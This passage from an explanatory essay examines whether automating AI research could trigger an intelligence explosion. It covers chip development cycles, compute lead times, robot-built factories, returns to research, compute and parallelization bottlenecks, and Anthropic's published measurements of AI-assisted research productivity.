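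Companies develop several generations of chips at once, which is how chips could double in speed every two years while some of the technology in them took decades to develop. But overlapping the work doesn't shorten the feedback loop. If a generation takes six years to develop and a new one appears every two years, AI running on today's chips can contribute from the start only to the generation that arrives six years from now. It can speed up the later steps of the generations already in development, but engineers have already made many of the important decisions about those.

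### Which steps AI had shortened by 2026

The clearest gains are in design. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, runs trained language models. It took nine months to go from the first code describing its circuits to tape-out, when engineers send the completed design to a factory. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'* that this stage used to take roughly 18 months to two years. That is a saving of roughly 9 to 15 months.

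Other descriptions make the gain look larger. OpenAI has said the nine months ran "from design to production", but according to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, they ended before the manufacturer, TSMC, received the design. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares the nine months with a usual two to three years, but that range starts from the first concept. Jalapeño took a little under two years from concept to unveiling.

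Nobody knows how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI had skilled engineers, who avoided difficult features such as stacked chips and co-packaged optics and used standard software for the final checks. A revised version of the chip reportedly does up to 25% more work for the same power, which suggests the first design left much room for improvement.

Some individual tasks have sped up much more. Each new manufacturing process requires redrawing a library of small standard circuits. This used to take eight NVIDIA engineers ten months, and now one GPU does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. But NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, thinks AI is still far from designing a whole processor without people.

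Checking a design for errors has become faster too, though the figures come from companies that sell the tools. Futurum Group's *Can Cadence Shorten Chip Design Timelines with ChipStack AI?* reports that the chip designer Tenstorrent verified three parts of a chip up to four times faster with Cadence's software. Synopsys (2026) claims that its new agent produces verified circuit code up to 50 times faster. Even if half the work in an 18-month design went 50 times faster, the whole design would still take a little over nine months.

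These savings all come before the factory starts work. For a chip that uses an existing process, design and the first wafers used to take a total of 21 to 29 months. A nine-month design shortens that to 12 to 14 months, and if design took no time, it would be 3 to 5. A company could then release new designs several times a year, but each would improve less on the last, because designers would soon run out of improvements possible with the same process. For this reason, Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat its nine-month cycle back to back. He said the manufacturing technology will not be ready, and "I don't want to tape out something that is 2% better".

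### Why larger computers take longer to build

More chips can also speed up AI research, even if the chips are no better. But a company that wants far more of them eventually needs new data centres, power stations and factories. Epoch AI estimates how an AI project's lead time, from planning to using the result, grows with the value of the company's computing hardware.

| Main task | Value of hardware | Lead time (years) |
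|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four or five years, about one year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch expects investors to spend in stages and wait for the results of each before paying for the next, because a mistake at this scale would be expensive. Longer lead times therefore slow the growth of computing power as well as delaying each project.

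In mid-2025, OpenAI's computing hardware was worth perhaps $15 billion, and its value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch estimates that it would do so in about 2035. This delay of about five years is more than one year for each tenfold increase because the delays from successive stages accumulate.

Much of the estimated delay would disappear if investors committed money to several stages at once, or learned to predict a model's value before building it. The length of the delay is also uncertain. Epoch's main estimate is a year for each factor of ten, but in its closing caveat it starts from eight months and considers four plausible. Projects can also finish faster than usual, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the typical one or two years. Epoch still expects a slowdown,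 but thinks it would affect training runs later than total computing power, because companies can devote a larger share of their computing power to training.

### Factories built by robots

Epoch mentions that robots might build data centres and factories faster, but calls the idea very speculative. In Forethought's more detailed account, *The Industrial Explosion*, AI would at first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Later, robots would do all the work in factories that make more robots, so their number would grow exponentially.

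American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so Forethought estimates that they could in principle reproduce their own equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

The estimate is optimistic for chip factories. Most manufacturers make food, cars or chemicals, and would need time to switch to making machines. An average factory takes one or two years to build, while a leading-edge chip factory takes four or five. Forethought itself concludes in an appendix that the first robot doublings would probably take a few years each. Robots already carry wafers between machines in modern chip factories, so better robots would save more time in construction than in production.

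Forethought expects robots to get cheaper as their numbers grow, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. Three would match the history of the whole economy. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on, for a total of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years. With five doublings per step, the total would be ten years. Starting from a two-year doubling would make either total twice as long. Forethought suggests that the fastest doublings would take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. We know from these animals that physics allows such speeds, but not how long it would take to invent a machine that copies itself that quickly and can also build a chip factory.

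### How far away the limits are

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the limit for chip technology is about six orders of magnitude above present chips. Their estimate includes the energy used for arithmetic but not the energy used to move data.

The energy needed to move data could limit how efficient chips become. With ordinary wires at half a volt, sending an 8-bit number one millimetre across a chip uses up to 0.15 picojoules, more than the 0.1 picojoules that a present chip uses for a whole operation. If a future chip did 1,000 operations for every number it moved that far, it could be only about a thousand times more efficient than today's, rather than a million, even if the arithmetic used no energy. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so better wires and switches could raise this limit, but somebody would first have to develop them.

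Even if the estimate of six factors of ten is right, it doesn't determine how quickly chips would improve. Davidson and colleagues note that progress could slow long before it reaches the limits. A three-million-fold gain requires about 22 doublings. If each generation of chips doubles efficiency, this takes 44 years at the old pace of 24 months per generation. It takes 34 years in the example where every generation needs 18 months of physical work, and about 14 and a half years if that work shrinks by 10% each generation.

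Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that distant limits affect speed because they leave more room for progress to accelerate. It gives a roughly 65% chance that AI-driven chip research would accelerate by itself. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. These unusually good returns make it less likely that chip research would quickly run out of ideas. But they only measure how much research an improvement needs, and don't include the time factories take to put it into production. Forethought treats those delays separately, and expects it to take many months to get a new technology into factories and make a useful number of chips. It also expects AI to shorten the delays, for example by inventing faster ways to build factories.

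For the next decade or so, the early gains in efficiency matter more than the distant limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the current kind of chip can become about 200 times more efficient, or about eight doublings. These would take 16 years at the old pace, 13 if AI sped up only the thinking, and nine and a half if physical work also took 10% less time with each generation.

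## AI research carried out on computers

New chips take time to manufacture, but most research on AI software needs only existing computers. To test a new training method, a researcher changes some code, trains a model and measures how well it predicts text. If the method works, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones, who can then improve the software again. In principle this could produce a software-only intelligence explosion, without the delays of laboratories and factories.

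Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software can sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software depends least on physical work, but Forethought thinks it is the least likely of the three to keep progress accelerating.

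Many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to start as a coding assistant and gradually take over whole research projects. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and some were found through searches for papers on self-improving AI.

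The interviews contain little about how long an intelligence explosion would take. A software experiment still needs computing power, and a large one can run for weeks. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up the tasks without repeating each other's work.

### When better software pays for itself

Researchers can make each improvement only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first, so later improvements usually take more work. For example, AI companies have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of text.

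Economists compare this growing difficulty with the growing supply of researchers by estimating the return to research, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and the next doubling takes less time than the last.

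The size of *r* also determines how much sooner each doubling of efficiency comes than the one before. If AI does all the research and no work overlaps, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, while the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table applies this formula to estimates collected by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

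| Return to research | Basis of the estimate | First ten doublings (years) | All doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | computer chess | 10.3 | no limit |
| 1 | break-even point | 5.0 | no limit |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's estimate for running AI models | 4.1 | 11 |
| 1.26 | computer vision | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 1.89 | language models | 1.7 | 1.8 |

A return (*r*) of 1.07 counts as an explosion, since efficiency would become infinite after 11 years. But the first thousandfold gain would arrive less than a year sooner than at a steady pace. Most of the debate is about whether *r* exceeds 1, but how far it exceeds 1 matters at least as much for the length of the delay.

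### Can researchers replace computing power?

The table assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. But a company with a thousand times as many researchers and no extra chips might be like a restaurant with a thousand cooks and one oven. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this with a standard economic formula:

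F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is research effort, *K* is computing power for experiments, and *L* is the work of researchers, human or AI. The weight γ sets how much computing power counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula is called a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same whatever the amounts of *K* and *L*. When σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

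Here is what happens to research effort if the number of researchers rises, computing power stays fixed and the two have equal weight:

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research labor is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and careful researchers might make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones.

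Whitfill and Wu assume that software efficiency *A* improves at the rate θA^φF^λ, where θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. They then ask when growth becomes explosive on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can completely replace human researchers.

If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1, which is the same as a return to research above 1. If σ equals 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. With equal weights, the return has to exceed 2, which is more than any estimate in the first table. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth explodes only if φ is above 1. In that case a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

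### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company should increase its computing power per employee by σ%. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

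The simplest version of the calculation gave σ = 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like good substitutes. As computing became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. If they had badly needed more researchers to use the extra chips, the share spent on staff would have risen instead.

The second version counts experiments instead of computing power. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers may need to test them near the size of the largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that such experiments have become more expensive, even though each operation costs less. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research computing by the computing it used for training to get the number of full-sized experiments it could run. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the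 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-sized experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true number changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an experiment.

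Both versions could be wrong, but there is still some reason to take the second seriously. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

### How large do experiments have to be?

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. An AI that was better at such predictions could learn more using the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, so their model leaves out one of the main ways intelligence might replace computing power.

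However, small tests may miss some of the most valuable improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 a year for runs at the scale of the largest models. In the extreme case, the size of the training run would limit how much better algorithms could help. Once AI researchers reached that limit, new methods would not help until they had more chips.

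The bottleneck argument also leaves out that better software can reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If efficiency doubles for both, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. An explosion then requires only φ + λ > 1, even if the two inputs are perfect complements. This reasoning fails if the company uses every gain to train a bigger model, because full-sized experiments then need more computing power too. But the company could stop enlarging its models for a year or two and use the gains to run more experiments instead.

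A shortage of computing power would tie progress to the supply of new chips instead of stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that kept the same share of the stock could run ten times as many experiments of a given size after about two years. That would be a very long wait for human-level AI researchers working a thousand times faster than people, but it is short compared with the time needed to run a drug trial or build a chip factory.

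### Trammell's limit on working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, research could be delayed if some steps have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

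Standard growth models allow for some duplication of research, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose productivity is supposed to double in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could achieve this, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

He therefore replaces the usual measure of research input with the smaller of two quantities:

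useful research input = min(raw research input, parallel capacity)

The second quantity is the amount of research that existing tools can divide, coordinate and combine. If a company has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy, it progresses as if it had 10,000, and doubling the million would not speed it up. Better tools raise this limit, and Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's work on agent teams, in which many AI agents share one project.

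What happens after AI research is automated depends on how fast this capacity improves:

| Growth of parallel capacity | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as raw research input | The explosion goes ahead as in standard models |
| Slower than raw input, but faster than technology itself | There is still an explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

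Two things limit the capacity, and one is the serial depth of experiments. If a line of research takes 20 week-long training runs, and each depends on the result of the last, it takes 20 weeks no matter how many other lines run in parallel. Extra chips can shorten each run only up to a point, because of the latency wall. A company also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

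The other is coordination. A million AI researchers would each need something different to do and some way of learning from the others' results. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share code and notes instantly and need no years of training, so he expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

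### Fewer copies, running faster

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who co-wrote the estimates of effective physical limits, made two points that count against a severe limit of this kind. He made them before Trammell's article appeared, while discussing the parallelization penalty in one of his earlier models.

Davidson first argues that part of the penalty in human research arises because a growing field hires people who are less good at the work. The millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first, so AI research should lose less as the number of copies grows.

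He also argued that a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. If 100 copies do only ten times the work of one because they get in each other's way, a single copy running 100 times faster would do ten times as much work as the whole group. The gain from speed is larger when more work is lost by running copies in parallel.

The second point is sound, but present hardware limits how much it matters. In the earlier example of a model with 120 layers, giving one copy 100 times as many chips made it only about 5.4 times faster, because of the delays between chips. The 100 slow copies do better, with ten times the work of one. The best choice is somewhere in between, since ten copies with ten times the chips each would run 3.9 times faster and together do about 12 times the work. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten a training run that the researcher is waiting for.

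Trammell doesn't claim that the limit will necessarily delay an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast parallel capacity grows, so he proposes an experiment to find out. Larger and larger teams of AI agents would work for a fixed period on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT with less computing. Researchers could see at what team size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period keeps the losses caused by working in parallel separate from the growing difficulty of a long project.

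He also suggests studying whether past improvements to NanoGPT's training depend on one another. A large team could have found independent improvements all at once, but would have had to find dependent ones in order.

### A singularity within six years

Other economists have reached much more dramatic results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields led to a singularity within six years.

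Growth in a network of fields can accelerate even if it wouldn't in any one field alone. For example, if a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the pace of further improvement by 0.6% in that field and by 0.5% in the other, growth in each field alone would slow, because 0.6 is less than 1. But a 1% improvement in both raises the pace of each by 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate. With more fields, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures their combined strength, is greater than 1.

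According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Tadepalli's paper contains a formula that helps to explain why. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and unlimited AI labour is available, the most that research can speed up is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now describes how easily one research task can replace another. With his central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks, 370 if it can do 90%, and more than 100,000 if it can do 99%. In the strictest case, σ = 0, it is only 2, 10 and 100, as in Amdahl's law. The human tasks hold everything back at any given moment, but if AI keeps taking them over, the ceiling can rise faster than research gets harder.

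This answer works for bottlenecks made up of human work. Automation alone cannot remove the wait for a three-week training run, because the run is not a task that an AI can take over from someone. Some of the economic feedback would also be slow, because chips from factories funded by the first burst of growth would hardly arrive before the six years were up.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to measure the feedback in software. Tadepalli's, dated 27 October, distinguishes between capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does with a given amount of computing. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold research back, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

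Tadepalli tracks capability using the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to humans, though the figure could be as low as 30%. He attributes a bit less than half of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to computing power.

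On these figures, capability improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency, with the return of 1.07 in the first table, barely meets the requirement. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges that the evidence allows, 49% led to an explosion, though he stresses that this is not a probability. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest progress in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it tests only whether AI labour can replace human labour. Even if it can, an explosion could still run short of chips.

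Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. On their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. To complete the loop, one point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1/0.065 is about 15. They note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

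The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, the evidence for any gain in engineers' productivity was weak. By April 2026, Claude's score had risen by 16 points and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably lower still. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

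They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. An average over all 16 points cannot show such a change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the rate over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

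### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's figures give very different impressions of how much AI speeds up AI research. In one test, the company asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. But in September 2026 Anthropic wrote in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall progress due to AI.

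The two findings don't conflict, because the 52-fold figure measures how fast the finished program runs, not how fast Claude does research. Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress on one part of AI development can produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. For example, if two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, cutting the cost of one by a factor of 52 cuts the total cost by a factor of only 1.96.

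Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code already using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Many engineers have worked on Anthropic's real training programs, which are probably much closer to their limits than the program in the test. Code speedups are also unusually easy to check, since a computer can time the result at once, while a new model design may look good in small tests and disappoint months later.

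Other measures fall between the two extremes. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite a comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. Writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress, but good decisions about what to try next could reduce the number of experiments needed.

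Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has taken over its research. According to Tadepalli, it sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated. The company said that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that share took no human time, then under Tadepalli's formula research could go at most 2.2 times faster with his central value of σ, and 1.35 times faster in the strictest case. On these models, a clear doubling of research speed would not be expected at 26%.

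The missing acceleration may have other causes. Researchers who used Claude in April were working on models that came out months later, so any effect on overall progress takes time to appear. AI may also have kept progress from slowing as the research grew harder. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too, which makes it hard to say how much of its progress is due to AI.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the automation of its tasks and published only the totals. It has reasons both to overstate its progress to impress investors and to understate it to reassure regulators. Outsiders can't check whether chips, coordination or human judgement is holding its research back.

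Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheap ways to find out what limits progress. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, computing power is the bottleneck. If doubling both would also achieve little, the work may have to happen in sequence, or ideas may be getting harder to find. At greater expense, the company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing power and measure what they achieve.
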